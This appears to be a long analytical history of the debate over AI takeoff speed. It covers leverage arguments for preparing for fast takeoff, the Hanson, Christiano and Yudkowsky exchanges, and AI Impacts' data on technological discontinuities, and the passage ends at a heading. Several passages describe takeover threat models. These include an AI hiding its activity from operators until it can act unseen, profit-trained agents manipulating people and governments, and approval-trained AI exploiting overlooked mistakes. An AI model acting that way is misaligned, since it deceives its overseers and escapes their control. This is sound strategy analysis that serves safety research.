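Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20% chance and would leave time for only 100 researcher-years of safety work, while a slow takeoff has an 80% chance and would allow 10,000. An extra researcher-year is then worth 0.2/100 = 0.002 if spent on the fast takeoff and 0.8/10,000 = 0.00008 if spent on the slow one. The extra year is therefore 25 times as valuable when spent on the fast takeoff, even though that scenario is only a quarter as likely.

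If the chance of a fast takeoff is *p*, the two values are equal when *p*/100 = (1 − *p*)/10,000, which gives *p* = 1/101. So preparing for a fast takeoff is the better choice unless its probability is below about 1%.

But early work may not apply to the AI that arrives. A fast takeoff caused by a new architecture is especially hard to prepare for, because nobody has seen the architecture. If early work is only a tenth as relevant to a fast takeoff as to a slow one, its advantage shrinks from 25 to 2.5, and working on fast takeoff is the better choice only if its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. If early work is equally irrelevant to both, the comparison stays the same.

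| Assumptions | Value of preparing for fast takeoff relative to slow, if fast has a 20% chance | Chance of fast takeoff below which slow wins |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slow takeoff brings 100 times the work | 25 | 1% |
| Early work is also a tenth as relevant to fast takeoff | 2.5 | 9% |
| Slow takeoff brings only 10 times the work | 2.5 | 9% |
| Only 10 times the work, and a tenth as relevant | 0.25 | 50% |

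In the last row the two corrections cancel the whole advantage, and the best policy is to prepare for whichever takeoff is more likely.

### What the result depends on

The total for a fast takeoff has to include all the safety work people do before it begins, and the field might grow a great deal in that time. Suppose people do 5,000 researcher-years of work before any takeoff, and a slow one then adds 10,000. The totals are now 5,000 for a fast takeoff and 15,000 for a slow one. At the same odds of 20% for fast and 80% for slow, preparing for the slow takeoff is better by a ratio of 4 to 3. So the argument was strongest for people who expected safety research to stay tiny until the takeoff started.

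The argument also depends on returns to research diminishing quickly. If each additional researcher-year added the same amount to the chance of success, nobody would have a reason to favour the neglected scenario.

In 2017 a commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's post asked whether their advice depended on how hopeful people were about each kind of takeoff. The same concern follows from Shlegeris's S-shaped curve, which rises fastest when the odds of success are even. A reply suggested that the adjustment should be modest. If the curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of the work done, an extra unit of work still does more where little work exists. Suppose success is 1% likely in the fast takeoff and 50% likely in the slow one. Neglect makes an extra unit of work 100 times more valuable in the fast takeoff, but the low chance of success makes it 25 times less valuable, which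 leaves a factor of 4. The fast takeoff is also only a quarter as likely, so the two choices come out almost exactly equal.

Early work can also attract later work, which the formula leaves out. Cotton-Barratt therefore made a second model with the opposite assumption, that a field grows in proportion to the work already done. If people have done 100 researcher-years of work so far, one more makes the field 1% larger, and it stays 1% larger than it would have been as it grows. An extra researcher-year today would then add 100 researcher-years to the 10,000 eventually done before a slow takeoff. This is the same 1% gain as in a fast takeoff, so the neglect of the fast takeoff no longer matters, and work on the slow one is four times as valuable because that scenario is four times as likely.

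Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models. His own question was about timing, and he collected estimates for it from colleagues at the institute, with "soon" meaning within twenty years and "later" meaning the five decades after that. By the median estimates, AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the earlier case, and the later case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so in the first model preparing for AI that comes soon is 3.3 times as valuable as preparing for later AI. The second model uses only the relative likelihood and how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so preparing for later AI is about 1.5 times as valuable.

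The individual estimates varied so much that the first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest figure for every factor and about 150 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt did not want to take the results at face value. He concluded only that neither choice was likely to be better than the other by several orders of magnitude, and that people might be neglecting the case where AI came soon.

Cotton-Barratt also thought the prospect of looking wrong in hindsight would put people off spending twenty years on such work, even when it was worth doing. If someone reasonably gives a scenario a 1% chance and prepares for it, then in most of the 99% of cases where it doesn't happen, people will know more by then and conclude that the chance had been close to zero all along.

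### Choices that change the takeoff

The formula assumes a fixed probability, so it does not suit decisions about which kind of AI to build or encourage, which can change which takeoff happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the community had paid less attention to this.

One example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Some safety researchers opposed it because people would find it harder to understand and control than a design with a clear internal structure. If a fast takeoff is certain, this is a good reason to avoid neuromorphic AI. But an AI that is hard for people to understand may also struggle to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

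Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a clear design leads to a good outcome in 50% of fast takeoffs and 90% of slow ones, while a brain-like design does worse in both, at 30% and 85%. But suppose the clear design leads to a fast takeoff 40% of the time and the brain-like design only 10% of the time. The overall chances of a good outcome are:

clear design: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 90% = 74%

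brain-like design: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 85% = 79.5%

The brain-like design is better overall, even though it is worse in each kind of takeoff. A planner who assumed a fast takeoff would choose the other design by mistake.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it made sense for safety researchers to study self-improving AI as a hedge. But they had a similar worry, that each paper about how powerful self-improvement could be might also encourage somebody to build it and bring about the fast takeoff the research was meant to guard against.

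### Whether early work can shape a slow takeoff

Brian Tomasik, who warned against confusing "acting as if" with believing, called the argument reasonable but thought a fast takeoff might be too unlikely for it to succeed. He found takeoffs of hours, days or months pretty improbable and suggested that a takeoff lasting a few years might be the best scenario to work on. He made these points in a comment on the post and in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

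Tomasik also thought that early efforts to influence how society approaches a slow takeoff could be very valuable. Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that most preparations for a slow takeoff would become obsolete as better solutions emerged. Tomasik replied that some early work lasts. For instance, mathematical limits on how efficiently an algorithm can solve a problem stay true whatever computers people build. Early ideas can also shape later debate, as the *Terminator* films still shaped press coverage of AI.

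This objection fits Cotton-Barratt's second model, in which early work influences what comes later. The strength of that influence is hard to estimate. The films show that an early image can last for decades, but they don't show that a safety researcher can choose which image lasts.

Tomasik's other objection applied to leverage reasoning in general. He thought people usually learn more by improving their forecasts than by refining their estimates of how much good they could do in each scenario. He compared refining those estimates to medieval philosophers working out which act of worship would please God most, when they would have achieved more by asking whether God existed. Good forecasts are also useful for many other decisions, and might reveal an unlikely scenario that is more worth working on than the one people currently focus on.

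*Superintelligence* also contains a leverage argument, which Tomasik quotes. Bostrom suggests that activists might do best to plan for governments that notice AI late, even if they think governments will probably end up in charge, because individuals have more influence when powerful institutions aren't paying attention. This argument concerns government involvement rather than takeoff speed, and Bostrom himself thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

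### Hanson's case for waiting

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought early work mattered more in a fast takeoff, but they did not think it was pointless in a slow one. Robin Hanson came close to saying it was when he wrote on Overcoming Bias in August 2017 that a fast, local takeoff was still the main reason for society to worry about AI at that time.

Hanson compared advanced AI to large organisations. Firms and governments are already more powerful than any person, and in a sense cleverer. People keep them in check through law, competition, social norms and politics, and outsiders rarely need to study how each one controls its staff. Hanson expected the same methods to work on AI unless one small project could suddenly outgrow everybody else. He saw only one other good reason for society to worry, which was if it wanted to keep all future generations under the control of the present one. He thought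 that would be very hard and not obviously worthwhile.

On 4 August he polled his Twitter followers on why AI risk was a priority now, if it was. The poll offered three answers: one AI takes over the world, the future has bad values by default, or property rights fail. Someone who thought foom likely and someone who thought it unlikely but worth preparing for would both have chosen the first answer, so the results can't be used to tell these views apart.

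Hanson explained the connection between speed and urgency more fully in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). If AI will arrive all at once, and people expect to wait about two centuries but have no idea when it will come, the chance of its arriving next year is about one in 200. Hanson thought that was high enough to justify doing something immediately. But if progress comes in many small steps, people can judge roughly how far they have come. If decades of work have brought them only halfway, they are very unlikely to cover the other half in five years.

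In that case he preferred to wait, because people would know more later and money saved now would grow. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 setting up a research field to prevent nuclear war. He also worried that if people raised the alarm too early, the public would learn to ignore it before the danger was real. Cotton-Barratt had mentioned a similar risk in 2015, but thought people could guard against it.

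Hanson advised waiting partly because he expected progress to be smooth and partly because he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Someone who agreed with him about smooth progress but expected human-level AI within twenty years would have much less reason to wait.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, drafted a reply to the 2017 post but published it only after Hanson returned to the subject. He gave several reasons for urgency that don't require a local takeoff. Property rights might not protect people from AIs far more capable than they are, even if thousands of AIs improve together. An AI that shares human values might also be more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level AIs lack those values, safer ones that arrive later may never catch up. AIs could take over the economy at a pace that seems slow to them but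 leaves people little time to respond. Highly capable AIs might also be able to change what people believe and want, and property law would not prevent that.

In the discussion that followed, Dai added that some safety problems are philosophical and might take a century to solve even if people began at once. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and thought people could do useful work once they saw what the systems were like. He explained that by the "main reason" he had meant the best argument, not what motivated people. He also conceded that a better test than speed was whether people would get a clear warning and could then move enough resources to the problem in time.

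That change both helps and hurts his case. A fast takeoff with ample warning would not require early work, but a slow takeoff with clear warnings still would if safety research can't speed up enough when funding arrives. Dai pointed out that a researcher who stays idle today does not add an extra researcher later. Money that a funder saves for later will do less good because the pool of funding will already be large.

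In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (2021), alignment researcher Steve Byrnes thought a takeoff lasting a hundred years would be slow enough for people to deal with the problem as it appeared. Ten years might be enough if somebody immediately found a simple, cheap solution that everyone could understand, but he thought it much more likely that people would have to work on the problem in advance.

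Hanson returned to the question in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022). He understood why people like Yudkowsky worked on a scenario they fervently believed in, but he was puzzled that many experts who rejected that extreme scenario still considered AI risk an urgent project. He did not object to small groups studying unlikely scenarios on proportionately small budgets, but he regretted that so many people who took the long-term future seriously used this scenario as their default.

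Cotton-Barratt's formula gives almost the same rule, but it includes the work of everyone who will join later, while Hanson applied this kind of rule only to the people working today. Under the formula, the total work on each scenario should be proportional to its probability. At odds of 20% to 80%, fast takeoff should receive a quarter as much work as slow takeoff. If a slow takeoff will eventually attract 10,000 researcher-years, people should keep working on fast takeoff until it has received 2,500, even if that takes up nearly all the effort available at first. So someone could accept Hanson's low odds and still defend the early field's heavy focus on fast takeoff, provided that enough people really would work on slow takeoff later.

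### When trial and error fails

The same style of argument continued after the focus on fast takeoff faded. The alignment researcher John Wentworth used it in his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers in most fields build something, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth argued that if this works for AI, people will probably survive anyway, because companies fix problems they can see. He concluded that most of the danger lies in cases where trial and error fails, and that safety researchers should concentrate on those.

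Fast takeoff is one such case, because it might leave no time for a second attempt. Wentworth did not consider it one of the most robust reasons for trial and error to fail. He gave more attention to problems that people can't see. In his example, a software manager pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, so the programmers stop their programs from reporting errors, which doesn't help the customers. Wentworth thought that training an AI on human approval would have the same effect, since it rewards the AI for mistakes that people overlook. OpenAI's simulated hand, which only appeared to grasp an object, is a small example of the problem, though the researchers noticed it.

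He also described a machine that designs a cheap fusion generator. The generator works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol was a real case of slow feedback. Its worst effects appeared only after decades of use, and no short laboratory test would have revealed them. All of these failures can happen without a fast takeoff.

A commenter objected that trial and error might only partly work, in which case a better method could make the difference between disaster and survival. Wentworth replied that such cases were rare, because ordinary commercial pressure would already produce so much trial and error that a little more from safety researchers would hardly ever be decisive.

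He also said he thought relying on trial and error would almost certainly fail. He had argued from leverage because that argument needed fewer assumptions and might persuade people who did not share his forecast. Someone who read only his essay could easily conclude that he was preparing for a case he thought unlikely.

*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) responds to Wentworth that people should try to make trial and error possible, rather than work on the cases where it is impossible. It argues that people have a poor record of solving hard problems by reasoning alone, because small errors accumulate when no experiment corrects them. If so, work on those cases has little chance of helping, despite the high stakes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had similarly advised people to push for a slow takeoff where they could, while preparing for a fast one. Wentworth has continued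 to use his argument, and *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* responds to his claim that it rules out using present methods to build an AI that reliably accepts correction.

### The same argument about short timelines

By the 2020s people were making a similar case for short timelines. If fully automated AI research is only a year or two away, few people will have time to help and the risk of an AI takeover is probably higher, so each researcher's work would count for more. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor disputed the conclusion in the January 2026 Forethought note that separates the probability of a scenario from its leverage.

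Timelines had shortened a lot since Cotton-Barratt's report. Ord recalled in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" had meant something like ten to twenty years. MacAskill and Taylor compared timelines of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and counted 2035 as medium.

They accepted that short timelines are more neglected, but pointed out that people can use extra years to gather resources and learn what to do. They estimated that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, had grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. But as money and people increase, each additional contribution does less.

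To compare how much avoiding an AI takeover would be worth at each date, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how likely a world without a takeover would be to avoid four other failures: extreme concentration of power, other global catastrophes, rule by people with bad values, and mistakes in working out or combining what people value. Taylor's overall estimates were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's were much lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but were also highest for 2035. The estimates for 2027 were lower than those for 2035 mainly because a rushed transition would make it easier for a handful of people to seize power, and those for 2045 were lower mainly because authoritarian countries would have more influence.

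They concluded that different people should plan for different dates, rather than everyone planning for 2035. They thought experienced researchers who could start immediately could probably do the most about AI takeover if AI came sooner, because such people would be scarce. Funders could do more nearer 2035, because it takes time to spend large sums well. People trying to improve the future in other ways should look more than ten years ahead, when civilisation is more likely to have survived to benefit. They both said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have changed which date scored highest.

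A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* agreed that people should take a wide range of dates seriously, but thought most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at about 50%. They also expected work done for an early arrival to remain useful if AI came later, and thought work aimed at later dates was less likely to help if AI came soon.

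The value of success also depends on takeoff speed, because a fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. But this would not have changed the answer in the worked example. If success in a fast takeoff is worth only two-thirds as much as success in a slow one, the advantage of preparing for the fast one falls from 25 to about 17. A tenfold error in estimating how much help will arrive, or how likely early research is to fit the AI that companies build, would change the result far more.

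## The case for continuous takeoff, 2016 to 2021

Leverage reasoning can also lead away from fast takeoff. In November 2016 Paul Christiano used it to argue for studying *prosaic* AI, meaning general AI that people build from existing learning methods, with far more computing power and a lot of adjustment but no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%. He thought one lesson of the previous thirty years was that learning algorithms with plenty of computing power can do surprisingly well compared with methods that depend on understanding how to think.

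Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work might be worth ten times as much if advanced AI arrived within fifteen years as if it arrived later. He also thought AI that came so soon was much more likely to be prosaic. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt had made a similar calculation about early and late arrival, but Christiano used his to decide what kind of AI to study.

He worried most about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. A program trained this way to run a business, with profit as its score, might sell better and cheaper goods than any human firm, but it might also manipulate people and influence governments. As long as the law could restrain it, people would benefit. Once such programs were more powerful than their owners and the police, people would need a way to train them to carry out human wishes, but people only knew how to train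 them to raise a score.

Many people thought it was too early to work on alignment, because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. Christiano answered that researchers could already write down code that might produce prosaic AI if they ran it with enough computing power, so the alignment problem was nearly as approachable in 2016 as it would ever be. He also argued that there was a limit to how much not knowing the details could reduce productivity. If there were five equally likely designs, each needing a completely different solution, a researcher who picked one would have a 20% chance of being right, so knowing the design in advance would make the work at most five times as productive.

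Some researchers, especially at MIRI, believed that nobody could make prosaic AI safe without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano thought the evidence for this was weak. If it was true, he wanted people to find out early, because they would then have to rely on agreements not to build such systems.

None of this required a slow takeoff, and he listed surprisingly rapid progress among the things that would make prosaic AI more dangerous. But the early picture of a sudden takeoff by a small project had depended heavily on a secret design, which prosaic AI doesn't need.

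### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, Google's laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It used one neural network where an earlier version had used two, and became better than any human in three days. That October, Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*.

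Hanson had argued that accumulated knowledge matters more than architecture, but AlphaGo Zero played better without the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over centuries. He had also expected AI companies to depend on parts and knowledge from many others, which would keep any one of them from getting far ahead, but DeepMind had pulled ahead with a simple program of its own. In about two years, Go programs had gone from being nowhere near beating a professional to being far better than all of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that this happened without any self-improvement. He admitted that he would not have predicted it and would have lost money betting against it.

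Hanson replied that he had never denied that AI could improve quickly at a narrow task. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, for example, and they do it with simple, general methods. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more useful tool of this kind. The dispute was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world at tasks spanning the whole economy. In his experience, people solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and finding one more tool doesn't change that. He thought AI progress, averaged over all tasks, had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

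Go is a weak test of this disagreement. Its rules are fully known, so a program can play millions of practice games without interacting with the outside world, and nobody can practice running a company that way. But Hanson's reply would apply to almost any single success, and some readers thought he was treating weak evidence as no evidence. One reader who leaned towards Hanson said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated would change their mind. AlphaGo Zero was only one case, but language models, which improved mainly through scaling, later provided a much longer record.

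### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on 24 February 2018. It defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise every takeoff would be slow, because output at least doubles over any four years of growth that include a one-year doubling.

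His main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would produce economic growth almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as the more intelligent one would. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that less powerful AI had already transformed.

Competition strengthens the argument. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on a less powerful AI that could still transform the world, and make enormous profits for those six months.

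In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, AI has larger effects earlier than in a fast one. He described the fast scenario as one where growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30% in between, and weaker AI systems matter little before the jump. In his own scenario, the years before superintelligence are already extraordinary. He still expected the whole process to take only a few years, and thought people could easily fail to cope unless they prepared.

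In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and then argued with Christiano directly (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He thought it was misleading to say that slow takeoff meant AI would have an impact "sooner". In a slow takeoff, AI has an impact longer before superintelligence arrives, but people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence itself to arrive later, so the impact may not come any sooner in calendar time.

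Yudkowsky accepted the first step of the main argument but thought it proved very little. An hour before Fermi's reactor reached its threshold, it was already close but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a digital currency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. After any breakthrough, he said, people can find an earlier system that resembles it and call the progress continuous.

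He had three reasons for rejecting the second step. First, a small technical difference can produce a large difference in ability, as with chimpanzees and humans. Second, the surrounding world has thresholds. For example, an AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would wait, because they would catch it if it acted, while one that could hide everything would act. Third, self-improvement could take an AI from helping with small research projects to superintelligence before any earlier version had much effect on the world.

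Yudkowsky's historical examples show that a nearly complete technology doesn't always have nearly the full effect, but not how often this happens, and he chose them because they were jumps. Christiano's argument is about what usually happens when many people are trying to profit from each intermediate version, which hardly anybody was trying to do with aeroplanes before 1903.

### Evolution, self-improvement and missing ingredients

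Yudkowsky had long used human evolution as evidence that intelligence can increase abruptly. Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees and humans for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness. A process that steadily improves one thing can change others abruptly, and the skills that let humans build power stations were a side effect. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so it should rise more smoothly. If general reasoning helps a lot, developers will build it in as early as they can, even in a crude and expensive form.

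Yudkowsky replied that evolution still shows what kinds of minds are possible. He argued that natural selection makes small genetic changes, so some small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must have opened up a huge range of new abilities at once. AI developers could come across a similar addition whatever they were aiming at. Christiano had given a reason why AI might be different, but in Yudkowsky's view he had not shown that it would be. Yudkowsky conceded that large language models might follow a somewhat smoother path, because training on huge amounts of text gives them broad but shallow competence.

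One reader raised the harder case of John von Neumann, who was far better at science and mathematics than most people despite having a brain of about the same size. Christiano thought his answer still worked there, though less well, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticizes Christiano's answer about evolution but ends up only slightly more favourable to a very fast takeoff. The essay adds that settling the whole dispute would make little difference to safety work, because Christiano's continuous takeoff is already much faster than in any mainstream view.

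Christiano applied his main argument to self-improvement, saying that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback does not work this way, and pointed again to the tiny difference between a reactor that dies down and one that explodes. The mediocre version might exist for only a month, or an hour, before the great one.

Christiano answered by comparing how fast people improve AI with how fast AI could improve itself. As AI gets better, its own contribution grows until it matches theirs. So if human researchers need about a year to make AI twice as useful, self-improvement takes over with a doubling time of about a year. To take over with a doubling time of ten seconds, it would have to skip every speed in between. He thought human culture must likewise have overtaken biological evolution when the two were about equally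 fast.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure such speeds, asking, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" This is a fair objection to any precise forecast, but it also applies to his side's prediction of a sudden jump in AI's ability to do research, which needs a scale too.

Christiano allowed for one exception. He thought a very fast takeoff was likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds, because unused ability would have built up.

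The remaining argument for fast takeoff was that AI lacks some vital ingredient, and that progress will leap once someone finds it. Christiano thought few technologies had developed that way, and that past AI applications had depended relatively little on single insights. He invited believers in fast takeoff to name their best examples. In the discussion after his essay, he said he knew of no new algorithm that had made an economically important task around a hundred times faster in one step. He added that even one case would change his view a little, and that he would change it a lot if such cases were common.

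Yudkowsky's list included nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, AlphaGo and the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. He added AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It had astonished specialists by combining many existing ideas that nobody else had managed to put together.

Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump in performance to a jump in spending. Individual programmers had set the earlier records in computer Go, and then a large laboratory took an interest. He predicted that a graph of playing strength against research spending would look unremarkable, though he admitted he didn't know the history in much detail. He expected such jumps to become rare once companies were investing trillions of dollars, because nobody could suddenly multiply that amount. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research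 went from $100 billion over its entire history to $1 trillion in a single year. He didn't know what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was small. He was surprised only when research produced something worth far more than it had cost.

### What they could bet on

The economic definition was a poor test of the two views. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation held back the economy more than a shortage of cleverness did. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but then had to wait for permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He would agree that no four-year doubling was coming, but he could never collect on a bet about it, because it would be settled only after everyone had died.

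This argument is about how quickly people adopt AI, and it can be right even if AI itself improves smoothly.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most clearly about the near future when they discussed Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant. Christiano expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, with annual income starting below $10 million and roughly doubling each year. He also expected them to speed up programming a great deal before anything more dramatic happened. Yudkowsky said he couldn't justify being very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

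Christiano complained that someone who makes no prediction can't claim afterwards that events proved him right. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the language model GPT-3 had already refuted Hanson's expectations. He said that AI between 2015 and 2020 had moved further from Hanson's view than he had expected, and he counted this as his own mistake. His confident claims were about what happens once AI is well beyond human ability. He expected the period before that to be turbulent and hard to predict, so years of gradual progress would be little evidence for or against his view.

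### Reasons to expect a jump

In 2018, the research group AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of eleven arguments for a jump in progress. The group started from the view that large jumps are very rare in technology, and asked whether AI has a special feature that makes one more likely. It found none of the arguments convincing, but called the question open and listed what would change its mind.

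Several of the arguments rely on copying. Once one human-level AI exists, its owners can run many copies, which seems to add a huge amount of intelligence at once. But all software can be copied. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without dramatic effect, because those computers already had a slightly worse one. Copying makes an existing jump larger, but AI Impacts couldn't see how it would create one.

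Another argument is that smooth technical progress can cross a threshold where its value leaps, as when boats improve until they can reach the next island. The reply is that people would spend more to cross such a threshold. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled at 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and the first such guns would be far better but also far more expensive. Bullet speed might jump while value for money rose smoothly. This reply holds only if people can see the threshold coming, which they did not with nuclear weapons. By the time physicists understood that such weapons were possible, it was already worth spending a fortune on them.

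AI might also be much better at some skills than others. A self-driving car has to be good at every skill driving requires before it can drive alone, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replied that people can usually combine a machine's strengths with their own before it replaces them, as drivers did with computer navigation. Some skills can't be combined this way, since a driver can't use a computer's reaction time.

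The group also doubted that self-improvement would be exceptional, because feedback loops are common and very few grow fast enough to dominate the world. It wanted measurements of how strongly each improvement in AI would speed up the next. It noted that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step might be only a little faster than the one before.

### Jumps in past technologies

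AI Impacts collected evidence on whether large jumps are rare in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it updated until 2020. The investigation covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. The researchers looked for likely jumps and asked the public to suggest more, so their results can give only a rough upper limit on how common jumps are in general.

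The group measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a machine's output stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If a new model reaches 800 five years later, that is a hundred years of progress in five, so the model arrived 95 years early. The group counted a jump of more than ten years as a discontinuity and one of at least a hundred years as a large discontinuity. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to stand well outside it.

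| Type of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Number of jumps |
|---|---:|---:|
| More than 10 years | 20 | 88 |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39 |
| More than 10 years and robust | 16 | 20 |
| At least 100 years and robust | 12 | 14 |

Ten events, including the invention of the atomic bomb, produced the fourteen jumps in the last row. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which added eleven more doublings at once. AI Impacts estimated that this equaled roughly 7,000 years of progress, but it found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

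Another jump came with the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858. Messages had previously taken more than a week by ship. The cable sent 98 words in 16 hours, which for short messages equaled 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. A ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) described how smooth progress can cause such a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have beaten the trend in crossing times by only about six years. Planes then became faster and flew further every year, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until 1919, when one could fly the whole way, at about four times the speed of the best liner. This is the kind of threshold Yudkowsky had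 in mind, and someone who plotted the range and speed of aircraft could have predicted it.

Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. They accounted for about 14% of the progress in the average trend. They also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of these a sharp change coincided with a jump. Jumps were much more frequent in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures, which fits Christiano's view that overall usefulness changes more smoothly. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years' progress.

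Another forecaster tried to avoid picking technologies because they had jumped, by taking 50 from a Wikipedia list. After reading about each one, the forecaster judged that 19 had probably had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the probable or possible discontinuities were big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies, whereas AI Impacts had assumed a very low rate in 2018. But these were quick personal judgements, and critics disputed several. The transistor was one of the twelve, for instance, although the type counted was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor.

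The 24% also covers a technology's whole history, while the dispute about takeoff is about a jump near human-level AI. The forecaster estimated that if a technology was going to have a jump, the chance of it happening in any one year was about 1%. Multiplying the two figures gives about 0.24% a year, or roughly 2.4% for a particular decade. For AI, the forecaster guessed a 30% chance of a large and robust jump at some point and, if there was to be one, a 2% chance of it happening in any one year, which comes to about 6% in a decade. These figures are too low if reaching human level makes a jump more likely, which the arguments about evolution and missing ingredients are meant to show.

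Measuring jumps in years can also hide large ones in a field that is already moving fast. In a discussion of the 50 technologies, one participant imagined a secret American project that had spent $1 trillion on AI, ten thousand times as much as the largest known projects, which cost about $100 million. But spending on computing power was growing so quickly that the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity. Another reader complained that almost anything looks continuous in hindsight if researchers examine enough variables. The gradual improvement of European ships, for example, did not protect the Aztecs from conquest.

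### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

Ben Garfinkel separated two claims that the classic picture of fast takeoff had combined. The first is that general AI will emerge suddenly from far less capable systems. The second is that an explosive aftermath will follow, in which AI quickly becomes much more powerful.

The arguments from human evolution, AlphaGo Zero and missing ingredients all support a sudden emergence. If they fail, the argument from copying also becomes much weaker, because the computers that would run the new AI would already be running one nearly as good. The argument from self-improvement doesn't depend on a sudden emergence. Self-improvement can begin with an AI that emerged gradually, and the aftermath may still be very short.

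Christiano imagined AI first doubling the speed of all AI research, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, then after three, and so on. If each doubling took half as long as the last, the intervals would add up to twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …). Real limits would interrupt the series before then, but most of the acceleration would still happen within a year, without any discontinuity. Years of gradual progress in language models before this acceleration began would be evidence against a sudden emergence, but much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research.

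## Language models measured against the old expectations, 2018 to 2025

In June 2018, four months after Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, OpenAI released the first of its GPT language models. It had 117 million parameters and was trained on about 7,000 unpublished books. Researchers then trained it a little further on each task. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several coherent paragraphs. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. A user could show it a few English words with their French translations, and it would often continue the pattern correctly without any more training.

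The design hardly changed between these models. Each was a transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers had introduced in 2017. OpenAI mostly made each new model larger and trained it on more text.

GPT-3 was trained to continue text, not to follow instructions. OpenAI then trained it to follow instructions with the method that had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, except that people now compared written answers. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was trained this way, and the more capable GPT-4 came out four months later. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer.

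### Smooth loss

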